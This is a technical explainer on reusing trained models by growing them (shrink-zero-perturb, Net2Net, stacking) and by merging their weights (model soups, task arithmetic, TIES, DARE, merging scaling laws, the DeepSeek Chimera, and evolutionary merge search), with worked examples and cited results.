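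The noise matters because a unit with only zero weights can't learn. Changing its outgoing weights has no effect on the output because the unit's value is zero, and changing its incoming weights has no effect because its outgoing weights are zero. Training therefore leaves these weights at zero, and the added units contribute nothing. When Mallik and colleagues grew a model from 32 million to 286 million weights without noise, the final loss was 2.76. Noise of only 0.0001 reduced it to 2.50, and the standard amount reduced it to 2.46.

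Shrinking the old weights helps the new units contribute. At first the new units carry only a faint signal from the noise, while the old ones carry everything the small model learned, so training tends to keep refining the old part. Multiplying the old weights by 0.4 makes the new units' relative influence about 2.5 times larger. In tests with three small models and three lengths of training, shrink factors (λ) between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best. When λ is close to 1, the old part dominates, and when it is close to 0, little of what the small model learned is left. The shrinking step comes from research on networks that gradually lose their ability to learn new things, a problem that matters more when a network is grown repeatedly.

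Several results suggest that exact function preservation isn't needed. In Mallik and colleagues' language models, every version of growth they compared got back to the small model's loss within a few steps, so the recovery period that Chen and colleagues worried about is short. Du and colleagues found that mixing 20% random noise into a strictly function-preserving widening method improved its average test score by 0.41 points after 40 billion tokens. Stacking, the best method in their comparison, doesn't preserve the small model's function.

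Rae and colleagues found something similar in 2021. Their tiled and copied models started with a high loss but recovered quickly. When they instead set the new weights to tiny values, to nearly preserve the original model's behaviour, the model ended up clearly worse than one trained from random weights. When they examined the weights, they found that the new ones had never properly integrated with the old.

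Preserving the function may even do some harm, because the easiest way to do it is to make copies, and copies are slow to become different from one another. Mallik and colleagues compared shrink-zero-perturb with HyperCloning on a model grown from 77 million to 287 million weights. After 2.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, early in the run, the loss was 3.14 for shrink-zero-perturb and 4.18 for HyperCloning. By 9.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, near the end, the losses were 1.67 and 1.69. The choice of growth method therefore matters a lot for a short run but little for a complete one.

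Function preservation still has advantages. On a toy regression problem small enough for hundreds of runs, Mallik and colleagues trained the large network with the small network's settings unchanged. This hurt Net2Net, which preserves the function, much less than it hurt shrink-zero-perturb. Net2Net also remained competitive for small, plain networks with short training runs. Someone who can't retune anything might reasonably prefer it.

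### How long the head start lasts

Mallik and colleagues trained language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights, all with eight blocks and differing only in width. Each model got 10, 20 or 30 tokens per weight. For a given target size, they started from small models of various sizes and compared the results at equal compute. The loss first falls and then rises as the growth factor (the ratio of target size to starting size) increases. The largest growth factor that still helps is the one at which the loss returns to that of a random start.

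That limit shrinks as training goes on. For a 287-million-weight target at 20 tokens per weight, growing by up to 12.4 times helped a sixth of the way through the run, but by the end the limit was 4.6. These limits are estimated from curves through a handful of points, and resampling the data moves the last one by about 2 in either direction. The growth factor that helped most at the end was about 2.3, hence the advice to double. Net2Net's limit fell from 7.6 to 1, so after the full run no amount of growth by that method beat a random start. Du and colleagues' results for widening agree.

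A likely reason for the limit is that the trained weights become a smaller share of the total as the network grows. If adding rows and columns of zeros doubles the number of entries in a matrix, half of them are trained weights, and at twelve times the original number, only a twelfth are. Mallik and colleagues found that the internal statistics of heavily grown models came to resemble those of models trained from a random start.

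The growth factors in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Mallik and colleagues count all the weights, while Du and colleagues leave out the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. In small models, these tables hold most of the weights. Mallik and colleagues' 32-million-weight model has a width of 256, so its blocks hold only 12 × 8 × 256², or about 6 million weights. Their 77-million-weight model has a width of 512 and 25 million weights in its blocks. Growing the first into the second multiplies the total number of weights by 2.4, but the number in the blocks by four. Du and colleagues find that the best factor is between 2 and 4. Without the tables, Mallik and colleagues' roughly doubled models grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 4, so the two recommendations agree better than they seem to.

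When the compute for the small model is included, growing loses its advantage late in the run. For the same 287-million-weight target, the largest useful growth factor was still about 4 after three-quarters of the run, but it had dropped to 1, meaning no growth, by the last eighth. Between those points, the run began its cool-down. Training runs usually finish by making the adjustments to the weights smaller and smaller, in this case over the last fifth of the run, and the loss drops noticeably as they do. The model trained from a random start seems to gain more from the cool-down than the grown one does.

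This makes Du and colleagues' more optimistic figures harder to interpret. They planned their runs for many more tokens than they had the machines to process, and stopped when more urgent jobs needed the hardware. As a result, their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, never finished declining. The comparison at 7 billion weights was fair because both models stopped under the same conditions, but it doesn't show which would have been ahead if the decline had finished. Rae and colleagues did compare against a completed run, at 9 billion weights, so their result is better evidence that adding layers can still save compute when training runs to completion.

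Du and colleagues tested whether the advantage of stacking survives very long training. They trained a 410-million-weight model on 750 billion tokens, over 1,800 per weight. The speed-up was 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion, and a curve through the data suggests that some advantage would remain after 8 trillion. So the gain fades slowly when growth adds layers, at least for a small model. But a speed-up measured this late in training can mislead, because the loss is falling so slowly that a very small difference in loss corresponds to many billions of tokens of training. Du and colleagues reply that small improvements in loss late in a run can matter a good deal for test scores. That may be true, but a 31% speed-up at that point doesn't make the model 31% better.

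The evidence that growth improves anything besides the loss is weaker. Du and colleagues' stacked 3-billion-weight model scored 2.1 points higher on average than the conventional one after 240 billion tokens. Mallik and colleagues tested a pair of 1.2-billion-weight models on six multiple-choice tests, and the grown one scored higher on all six, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, but both models were close to guessing on several of them. On MMLU, where random guessing among four options would score 25%, the grown model scored 26.4% and the other 26.0%. Mallik and colleagues describe the comparison as a sanity check, and it is hardly more than that because it includes only one model of each kind.

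### Why few large models are grown

Few developers of the largest models use growth, perhaps mainly because hardly anyone has shown that it works at that scale. In 2024, Du and colleagues knew of only one language model, FLM-101B, whose developers had used growth to speed up pretraining at a scale of more than a few billion weights. Its developers, who advertised a training budget of $100,000, grew it in stages, adding new units with random weights behind a mask that at first kept them from affecting the output. They did not train a second copy from random weights for comparison, so it is unknown how much compute the method saved, if any. Two other models, LLaMA Pro and Solar, use variations on stacking.

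A control experiment at that scale would cost as much as the run that growth is supposed to make cheaper. Smaller controls are affordable but still expensive. Mallik and colleagues used between 39,000 and 50,000 GPU hours on their language models, and that included only two runs with 1.2 billion weights, one of which was grown. A laboratory that wants to know whether growth works at 100 billion active weights has to extrapolate from tests like Du and colleagues' at 7 billion weights and DeepMind's at 9 billion. The DeepMind results suggest that the gains get smaller as models get bigger.

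The possible gain also does not seem to justify the risk. Saving a third would be worth a great deal of money, but growth achieves this only if the final model is just as good. Rae and colleagues' 7.1-billion-weight model ended slightly worse than the comparison model trained from a random start. A developer that plans to offer a model to millions of people for months would not want a slightly worse one. Rae and colleagues wrote that some of the efficiency methods they tried brought "minor gains at the expense of considerable code and/or operational complexity".

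Growing a network also means retuning its training settings. Chen and colleagues found that a grown network needed an initial learning rate about a tenth of the usual one. Mallik and colleagues scaled the settings from the small model to the large one with a set of rules called μP. On their toy problem, the result was nearly as good as a search through 216 combinations of settings at the target size. A full search with a large language model would take many times the compute that growing it saves, so μP would remove much of the difficulty if this result holds for large models.

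Growth also limits how much a new model's design can differ from the old one's. The rules from Chen and colleagues work only when the large network resembles the small one, and they hoped for a way to transfer knowledge between different architectures. Laboratories often change the design between generations, for example by moving from dense models to mixtures of experts. Upcycling handles that change, but a new kind of attention or a new way of splitting text into tokens can leave much of the old model unusable.

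Growth helps least in long training runs. As an example of a long run, Du and colleagues cite Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. Heavy training also makes released models worse starting points for growth. Mallik and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liew and Kato that growth yields smaller gains when the small model has had too much training. Du and colleagues got their best results from small models that had stopped training early, which developers rarely publish.

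## Combining models by averaging weights or adding weight differences

Merging avoids the further training run needed after growing a network. The arithmetic takes minutes, and the merged model is normally no larger than a single parent. Merging's potential to produce a successor depends on whether a merged model can do anything its parents could not, which researchers still dispute.

### Averaging fine-tuned copies

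Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the copy that scores best and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the copies' weights. The simplest method averages every copy. The recommended method, the greedy soup, starts with the best copy and tries adding the others from best to worst, keeping each one only if the average then does at least as well on images set aside for this test.

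Both recipes were tested on 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The best single copy labelled 80.38% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The average of all 72 got 79.97%, because some of the copies were poor. The greedy soup kept five copies and got 81.03%. The gain was larger on five harder variants of ImageNet, one of them made of sketches, where the greedy soup got 50.8% and the best copy got 47.8%. With a much bigger image model, a soup of 14 of the 58 copies reached 90.94%, against 90.72% for the best copy, and beat the previous record by 0.06 points. Gains on text classification were mostly under one point.

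So a soup can slightly outperform each of its ingredients. The ingredients all learned the same task, and averaging their weights cancels some of the quirks each picked up in training. Averaging the outputs of several models, known as an ensemble, works somewhat better, and a greedily chosen ensemble of the CLIP copies scored 81.90%. But an ensemble runs every member on every image, while a soup takes the compute of one model.

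### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different tasks. They worked with task vectors, the difference that fine-tuning makes to each weight, and added a multiple λ of their sum to the base model:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(\tau_1+\tau_2+\dots)$$

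Here is the calculation for four weights of an imaginary model, with λ = 1:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Maths version | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Coding version | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Maths task vector | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Coding task vector | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Base plus both vectors | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

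The merged model gets both changes in full on the first two weights, because each skill changed a different one. On the third weight, the two changes have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the merged value matches neither the maths version nor the coding version. With λ = 0.5 the result would be 2.2, −0.7, 0.45 and 1.1, which is the average of the two versions. Averaging two models is therefore a special case of adding task vectors.

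Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks, from reading house numbers to recognising satellite photographs. Adding any two of the resulting weight-difference vectors to CLIP gave a model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned on a single task. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Most of the vectors were at close to 90 degrees to each other, so moving along one hardly moves the model along another. The exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that these angles are why the merged tasks interfere so little.

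Subtracting a task vector, the change in weights produced by fine-tuning, can reduce a behaviour. "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, which made 57% of its output toxic. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model cut its toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8% and made it only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

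The vectors pointed in nearly their final direction after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a short run can produce a usable one when compute is limited. A high learning rate during fine-tuning harms the merged model more than the separate ones. This matters when merging published models, because the people who publish them don't usually choose their settings with merging in mind.

### Trimming conflicting changes: TIES and DARE

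The third weight in the example shows how merges go wrong. Two methods from 2023, TIES and DARE, alter the task vectors before combining them so that this happens less often.

Suppose a third model, fine-tuned on legal texts, changes the third weight by −0.2, so the three changes are −0.4, +0.3 and −0.2. TIES first sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero, which in the example would remove the two changes of 0.1 to the fourth weight. Then, for each weight, it picks the direction in which most of the models changed it, here downwards. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction, −0.4 and −0.2, which gives −0.3. Plain averaging would give −0.1, a change too small to suit any of the three tasks. However, TIES completely discards the coding model's change to this weight.

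DARE randomly drops some of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights and scales up the rest. If it drops half of the maths vector, it might keep the changes to the first and fourth weights and double them, from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. If it drops 90% of every vector, any two vectors will both change only about 1% of the weights. Dropping that many can work only if fine-tuning spreads a skill over so many weights that a random tenth of the changes, made ten times larger, has much the same effect as all of them.

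How much these refinements help is unclear. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, the paper on a free merging tool, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. On all six of their tests, plain weighted averaging matched or beat TIES, and it beat a combination of DARE and TIES. They tested only one pair of models with one choice of settings, but Hitit and colleagues' larger comparison also found that simply adding the task vectors was the only method that reliably improved on the base model.

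### Why the parents need a common base

All of these merges use models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one.

One reason is that the order of the units in a layer has no meaning. Take two small networks, each with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$\text{A: } W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\ W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{B: } W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\ W_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

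For the inputs 2 and 1, the hidden units of network A are 2 and 1, and its output is 2 − 1 = 1. In network B the hidden units are 1 and 2, and the output is −1 + 2 = 1. B is A with its two hidden units swapped, so the two networks give the same output for every input. But averaging the networks combines the weights of different hidden units. The first matrix becomes all 0.5s and the second all zeros, so the output is always 0.

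This property, known as permutation symmetry, causes much more trouble in larger networks. The number of ways to order 4,096 units has about 13,000 digits, and nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same order. Git Re-Basin, a method from 2022, reorders the units of one network to try to match the other's as closely as possible before averaging. In the example, swapping B's units back would make the two networks identical. Real networks from separate runs also differ in ways that no reordering can remove, so the match is only approximate. Goddard and colleagues say that methods of this kind don't yet have "the wide adoption and success" of merging models that share a starting point.

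Fine-tuned models avoid the problem because they inherit the order of their units from the base model, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange them. Wortsman and colleagues measured the error at points on the plane that passes through a base model and two fine-tuned copies. The error formed a bowl, and none of the three models was at its lowest point. A straight line between the two copies stays inside the bowl, so their average also has a low error, sometimes lower than either copy's.

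Averaging two networks can fail even if they start from the same random weights. Wortsman and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ImageNet with the same starting weights and settings, changing only the order of the data. The average of each pair did no better than guessing. When the two networks trained together for a while before they separated, averaging did no harm. Sharing some training was therefore enough, and models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint share all of pretraining.

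This seriously restricts an AI that is trying to improve itself. It can merge only models that descend from the same pretraining run, so it can't merge models that two laboratories pretrained separately, even if their designs are identical. These families of models can be large, though. Ilharco and colleagues counted over 3,000 public models fine-tuned from one version of BERT, an early language model.

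### What adding more models gains

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit of merging changes with the number of models merged and with their size. They started from seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each size they fine-tuned nine specialists, five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in coding. Then they merged subsets of the nine with four methods, including TIES and DARE, and scored the results by their loss on held-out text. The study produced 10,866 merged models. The average loss for a base model of size *N* and *k* merged specialists followed the formula

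$$\text{average loss}=L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

The first term is a floor on the loss that stays the same however many specialists are merged. The second falls quickly at first and then slowly as specialists are added, and *b* is a small correction, below 0.5 for plain averaging. Wang and colleagues estimated *L*∞ and *A* from the data. For algebra at 32 billion weights, their fit gives a loss of 0.254 for one specialist, 0.217 for five and 0.213 for nine, with the floor at 0.207. Across all sizes and subjects, five specialists gave 85% of the improvement between one and nine, and six gave 90%.

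The derivation explains the shape. Each specialist's task vector is a common part μ, the average over all specialists, plus a part of its own. A merge of *k* specialists with equal shares moves the base model by the average of *k* vectors, which is μ plus an error. The errors tend to cancel, and the variance of an average of *k* random quantities is 1/*k* of the variance of one. Near the point that μ leads to, the loss is roughly a bowl, so an error in the weights raises the loss in proportion to its square. The average penalty is therefore proportional to the variance, and falls as 1/*k*:

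$$\text{average loss}\approx L(\theta_{\text{base}}+\mu)+\frac{1}{2k}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

*H* measures how steeply the bowl curves in each direction, Σ measures how much the specialists differ from one another, and Tr(*H*Σ) sums the product of the two over all directions.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight with a base value of 0, its loss is (*w* − 3)², and half of a large pool of specialists change the weight by 1 and half by 3. The average change is 2, so the floor is (2 − 3)² = 1. A random specialist has an average loss of 2, since its loss is either 4 or 0. Merging two random specialists gives an average loss of 1.5, merging five gives 1.2, and merging more never brings the average below 1. Yet half of the specialists already had a loss of 0. The law describes how a merge compares with a typical parent, but not directly how it compares with the best one.

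This counts against the idea that merging can produce successor models with little compute. Adding specialists moves the loss towards the floor, but the floor depends on the base model and on what fine-tuning taught the specialists on average. Lowering the floor takes a larger base model or better specialists, and both need training. At 32 billion weights, going from one specialist to nine reduced the average loss by 12.8%. Going from a base model of 0.5 billion weights to one of 32 billion reduced the loss of the nine-way merge by 41.9%. The specialists had also learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so some of the improvement that the merges combine came from a stronger model.

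An AI might do better than a typical merge by testing many combinations and keeping the best one, or by using unequal shares, which the derivation doesn't cover. Automated searches do this. But merges of more specialists vary less in quality, so there is less to gain from picking the best one. With plain averaging at 32 billion weights, the standard deviation of the loss fell from about 0.03 for two specialists to about 0.006 for eight.

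The advice to stop at about five specialists looks less general than the formula. In a pool of nine, "most of the gain" means most of the gain from merging all nine. Wang and colleagues also tried 16 specialists on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The average loss fell from 0.777 with two specialists to 0.705 with six and 0.644 with all 16, so only 54% of that improvement came by the sixth specialist. The formula still fits, but *b* has to be about 5. More varied specialists may have more to add.

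Merging takes very little compute. Averaging nine specialists of 72 billion weights took 38 minutes of computing time, and doing so at all seven model sizes took 1.14 GPU hours. These times don't include fine-tuning the specialists.

### Whether a merge can do something new

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into five specialists, in mathematics, code, several languages, safety and following instructions, and tested merges of every combination. To show which abilities a merge keeps, the table gives percentage scores on each test for the merge of all five and for the average and best specialist.

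| Test | Average specialist | Best specialist | Merge of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 18.0 | 46.8 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 36.9 | 83.5 | 67.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 25.1 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| ARC (science questions) | 39.0 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 48.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.5 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
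| MBPP+ (short programs) | 48.1 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 29.6 | 54.3 | 42.1 |

The merge was at least as good as the average specialist on every test, as the scaling law would suggest. But it beat the best specialist on only two of the eight tests, by about one point, and scored far below it on mathematics and instructions. A five-way merge with equal shares includes at most a fifth of each specialist's change, so strong skills get diluted. Merging also weakened the safety training. The safety specialist resisted 82% of the harmful requests in one test, while the merge resisted only 43%.

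Surprisingly, some merges of only two specialists scored much higher on GSM8K than either parent. One pair scored 27% and 22%, and their merged model scored 54%. Another pair, with 38% and 27%, also gave a merged model that scored 54%. Neither pair included the mathematics specialist. Each fine-tuning run may have damaged some of the base model's mathematical ability, and averaging may have cancelled part of the damage. This seems likelier than the merge creating a new ability, but it is hard to be sure without the base model's own score on the test. Not every pair improved, and one did worse than both of its parents.

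Goddard and colleagues' medical merge fits this explanation. Meditron scored 33.1% on MMLU, below the 46.4% of Llama's chat model, probably because it had lost some general knowledge during its medical training. A plain average of the two models' weights scored 48.4% and beat both parents on all six tests, three of them medical. It never beat the better parent by more than about three and a half points. Klagges and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a TIES merge of DeepSeek's mathematics and coding models beat both parents on reasoning tests.

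The best evidence for new abilities comes from what Ilharco and colleagues call task analogies. They wanted a model that could tell positive from negative reviews on Yelp without showing it any labelled Yelp reviews. So they fine-tuned one model on labelled Amazon reviews and two others just to predict the text of Amazon and Yelp reviews, and computed

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp labels}}=\tau_{\text{Amazon labels}}+(\tau_{\text{Yelp text}}-\tau_{\text{Amazon text}})$$

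The bracket is meant to contain whatever is different about Yelp. With a small version of T5, a text model, the analogy gave 89.9% accuracy on Yelp. The Amazon-trained model scored 88.6%, and a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews scored 91.1%, so the analogy closed about half of the gap. With the largest T5, it closed only a fifth. In a similar experiment with photographs and sketches, the analogy helped about as much as collecting a hundred labelled examples.

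*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that adding task vectors with well-chosen multipliers can produce a model that succeeds on a task none of the vectors came from. The proof covers a simplified setting in which every task is a yes-or-no classification based on a telltale pattern. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* cautions that networks are so far from linear that adding vectors can produce behaviour you wouldn't expect if they were linear.

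The merged models beat their best parent by a few points, restore something that fine-tuning had damaged, or carry a known skill over to a related subject, which doesn't make any of them a successor. The published scores are averages over whole tests, so they can't show whether a merged model solved any problem that the base model and every parent got wrong. Checking that would take little more than a list of each model's answers.

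### The DeepSeek Chimera

Most of these experiments used fairly small models, but TNG's Chimera combines two models with 671 billion weights each, both derived from DeepSeek-V3. One is R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The other is V3-0324, an updated V3 that answers directly and much more briefly.

The two parent models are mixtures of experts. In all but the first three of their 61 layers, one shared expert processes every token, and the router also sends each token to 8 of 256 routed experts. Klagges and colleagues compared the parents' weights tensor by tensor and found that the routed experts differed throughout the network, while the shared experts differed mostly in the last layers. They then mixed the parents in many proportions, merging either all the weights or only the routed experts. They also tried merging only the tensors that differed by more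 than a threshold and keeping the V3-0324 weights for the rest.

Raising the threshold made the answers shorter without lowering the scores, until the merge began to lose R1's routed experts. Klagges and colleagues inferred that R1's reasoning ability is largely in those experts, and that the rest of V3-0324 could work with them well enough. They therefore built the released model without averaging, taking all the routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the router, from V3-0324.

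Chimera scored about as well as R1 and wrote about 40% fewer tokens. The same hardware can therefore answer about 1.7 times as many questions, which helps anyone who is short of chips.

Klagges and colleagues looked for the point at which written-out reasoning appears by starting every answer with the marker that opens R1's reasoning and counting how often the model went on to write the closing marker. Models with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually did, while those with less generally didn't. Answer length also rose steeply around the halfway point, but test scores improved gradually. A small change in the mixing proportions can therefore add or remove a behavior even when overall ability hardly changes, so it is risky to assume that a merged model will behave like a blend of its parents. None of the mixtures they tried was broken, which surprised them.

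The tests were narrow. Klagges and colleagues compared mixtures using an "intelligence score" that averages results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations. They added a coding benchmark for the final model. They ran the tests themselves and admit that the set isn't "fully comprehensive". They also left out R1-0528, an update to R1 that DeepSeek released shortly before they published.

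### Merging in production

People use merged models in practice. TNG adopted Chimera for internal work, and by late May 2025 the model was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day on Chutes, a public service for running models. Goddard and colleagues report that users of their tool have merged thousands of models, and they list several specialised ones, including the medical models BioMistral and Aloe. The tool loads only the weights it needs for each step, so it can merge large models on a laptop with no graphics chip.

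Larger developers have also combined model weights. Klagges and colleagues cite Cohere's 2025 report on Command A, its language model for businesses, among earlier work that builds models from the weights of other models. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging weights from different points in a single training run is popular, and they did this when fine-tuning their largest image models.

Further training often does better than merging when developers compare the two. Klagges and colleagues describe a test by the team behind Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025. The team wanted shorter chains of reasoning, so it merged a model that reasoned at length with one that reasoned briefly, and also trained a model with a penalty for long answers. The trained model used its tokens more efficiently. Another group found it hard to shorten the answers of merged models with 14 and 32 billion weights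 without losing reasoning quality. DeepSeek used another training run to combine the specialist models for V4, although V4 would seem to be an ideal case for merging.

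## Automated search for better merges

The merging scaling law describes the average merge, and most people who merge models still choose the parents and proportions by intuition. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI note that many regard merging as "black art or alchemy". They automated the choice with a program that tries many recipes, scores each one and keeps the best, aiming for a merged model that beats every parent.

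### The recipe as a list of numbers

Akiba's team started from three models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which are good at mathematics in English. They merged them with DARE and TIES, using two settings for each parent. One is a multiplier for the parent's task vector, and the other is its density, the share of its changes that DARE keeps. A recipe is therefore a list of six numbers, and the search for a good one goes as follows:

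1. All six numbers start at 0.5. An algorithm called CMA-ES draws nine recipes at random around that point.
2. The program builds the nine merged models and gives each of them the same 1,069 school maths problems in Japanese. An answer counts only if the final number is right and the reasoning is in Japanese.
3. CMA-ES moves the centre of its next draw towards the recipes that scored best, and widens or narrows the range for each number according to what worked.
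4. After 1,000 recipes, the one with the highest score is the result.

The winning recipe had similar multipliers for all three parents, and they added up to nearly 2. In a plain average they would add up to 1, so the search had found that amplifying the parents' changes helped. The recipe also kept far more of the Japanese model's changes than of the other two models', probably because the Japanese model had been trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, and DARE's random dropping works badly on models with that much further training.

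The second search leaves the weights unchanged and changes the order in which the layers run. With two models of 32 layers each, text might pass through some layers of the first, then some of the second, then back again. There are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible routes of up to 60 steps, too many to search. So Akiba and colleagues lined up three copies of all 64 layers, each in the normal order, and gave each of the 192 places an on/off switch. A layer can fail when its input comes from a layer it didn't originally follow, so the search also sets a scaling factor for each jump between layers. It tested 12,800 candidates on 200 problems each.

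### A mathematics model that answers in Japanese

The final scores come from a separate set of 250 problems. The second column gives the average over nine general tests of Japanese, which the search did not use.

| Model | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (English maths) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (English maths) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
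| Merge with off-the-shelf settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Merge from the recipe search | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merge from both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

Searching over recipes gives a large gain. The second search adds 3.2 points, or eight problems out of 250, which could easily be chance. It also makes the model bigger (10 billion weights instead of 7 billion) and worse at general Japanese. Running layers in a new order without first merging the weights gave only 36.4%.

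Akiba and colleagues describe the merged models as having "emergent capabilities", and their results give this some support. Their chart of all 250 problems includes some that the merges solved and all three parents got wrong, which is a new ability if the test is success where every parent fails.

I think that test is too weak here, though, because it counts a correct solution written in English as wrong. WizardMath solves 83.2% of the same kind of problem when both the question and the answer are in English, so its 18.4% in Japanese mostly reflects a language barrier. Akiba and colleagues looked at problems that a larger merge solved and its mathematical parent didn't, and found two main patterns: the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, or it had misread the Japanese or made a reasoning error. The merge therefore combines two existing abilities, and it still does worse in Japanese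 than one of its parents does in English.

The best evidence that the merge did more than add translation to a maths model is a word problem that depends on knowing that Setsubun, a Japanese festival, falls on the day before the first day of spring. WizardMath, the maths model, got the problem wrong even in English translation, and only the merged model got it right. Even so, the cultural knowledge and the mathematical reasoning were probably each already present in one of the parents. If all the parents lack some kind of reasoning, a search over their proportions can't be expected to supply it.

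The search still relies on human judgement, because people chose the three parents and the test. To see how much the choice of parents matters, Akiba and colleagues added irrelevant models, such as a German one and a biomedical one. Adding four of these lowered the score from 50.0% to 48.4%, and adding eight lowered it to 40.8%. The 50.0% baseline is slightly lower because they had to modify the method to handle more models. A careless choice of parents therefore lowers the score but doesn't ruin the merge. The result also held up when they replaced WizardMath with a different maths model for licensing reasons, and the new merge scored 52.4%.

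### Scoring costs more than merging

Building a merged model with 7 billion weights takes perhaps ten arithmetic steps per weight, or 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. If a problem and its answer come to about 300 tokens, scoring that model on 1,069 problems takes

$$2 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times 1{,}069 \times 300 \approx 4.5\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is some 60,000 times as much. The full search over 1,000 recipes takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1,300 times less than pretraining a 7-billion-weight model. This is cheap, but it is no longer free, and it is about the same as fine-tuning on 100 million tokens.

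The compute used by the search also complicates the comparison with fine-tuning in the table. Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 problems they had used for scoring, so both methods had the same data. But three training passes over those problems take about a hundredth of the compute of 1,000 scoring passes. The search makes better use of scarce data, but nobody has shown that it makes better use of compute.

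By the rule of six, the extra Japanese training of one parent took about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, over 900 times as much as the search. Akiba and colleagues put it at more than 10,000 GPU hours, and give this as one reason they couldn't train a comparison model on all the parents' data.

Other search methods also spend most of their time testing candidates. *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes whole models instead of recipes. Its method takes one model, adds a scaled difference between two others, keeps that change for a random part of the weights, and replaces the original only if the result scores higher. The paper estimates the running time by multiplying the numbers of generations, models and test questions by the time per question. It leaves out the time for the weight arithmetic, which is negligible.

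A search takes less compute if it tests each candidate on fewer questions or tries fewer recipes. Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Mergenetic*, free software that scores each candidate on a sample of the questions. It can also estimate the full score with item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that infers overall ability from the answers to a few well-chosen questions. The search can then run on a single, fairly good consumer graphics card. They repeated the Japanese maths experiment with one Japanese parent and one maths parent, scoring each candidate on 100 problems, and the merge beat both parents by 10 to 20%. In another test, a merge of four models that specialised in Italian, English, German and Dutch beat all of them, by up to 19% on a set of science questions.

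*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries fewer recipes. Each recipe is a set of ten multipliers, one for each specialist. CMA-ES draws new candidates at random from a range that it keeps adjusting, whereas EvoGM trains two small networks on the recipes it has already scored. One learns to turn a poor recipe into a good one, and the other learns the reverse, which keeps the first from turning every recipe into the same one. With specialists of 8 billion weights, EvoGM scored 1,280 candidates, 160 for each of eight tests, in under six and a half hours.

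Halfway through, EvoGM replaces the ten specialists with the ten best merges so far and starts again. Each merge's task vector is a weighted sum of the original task vectors, so any weighted sum of the new ones is also a weighted sum of the originals. The second round can reach proportions that the first round's limits ruled out, but it still combines only the original task vectors.

### When the test picks the winner

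When a search keeps the recipe with the highest score, that score is partly luck. Suppose 1,000 recipes give equally good models, each able to solve half of all problems of some kind. On 100 problems, their scores will have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, and the highest will be about 66%. On 1,069 problems, the standard deviation falls to about 1.5 points and the highest score to about 55%. Both winners would score around 50% on a fresh test. Merges of the same parents tend to fail on the same problems, so real scores vary less than this, but picking the highest always biases the result upward. This bias is the main reason to distrust reported gains from merging.

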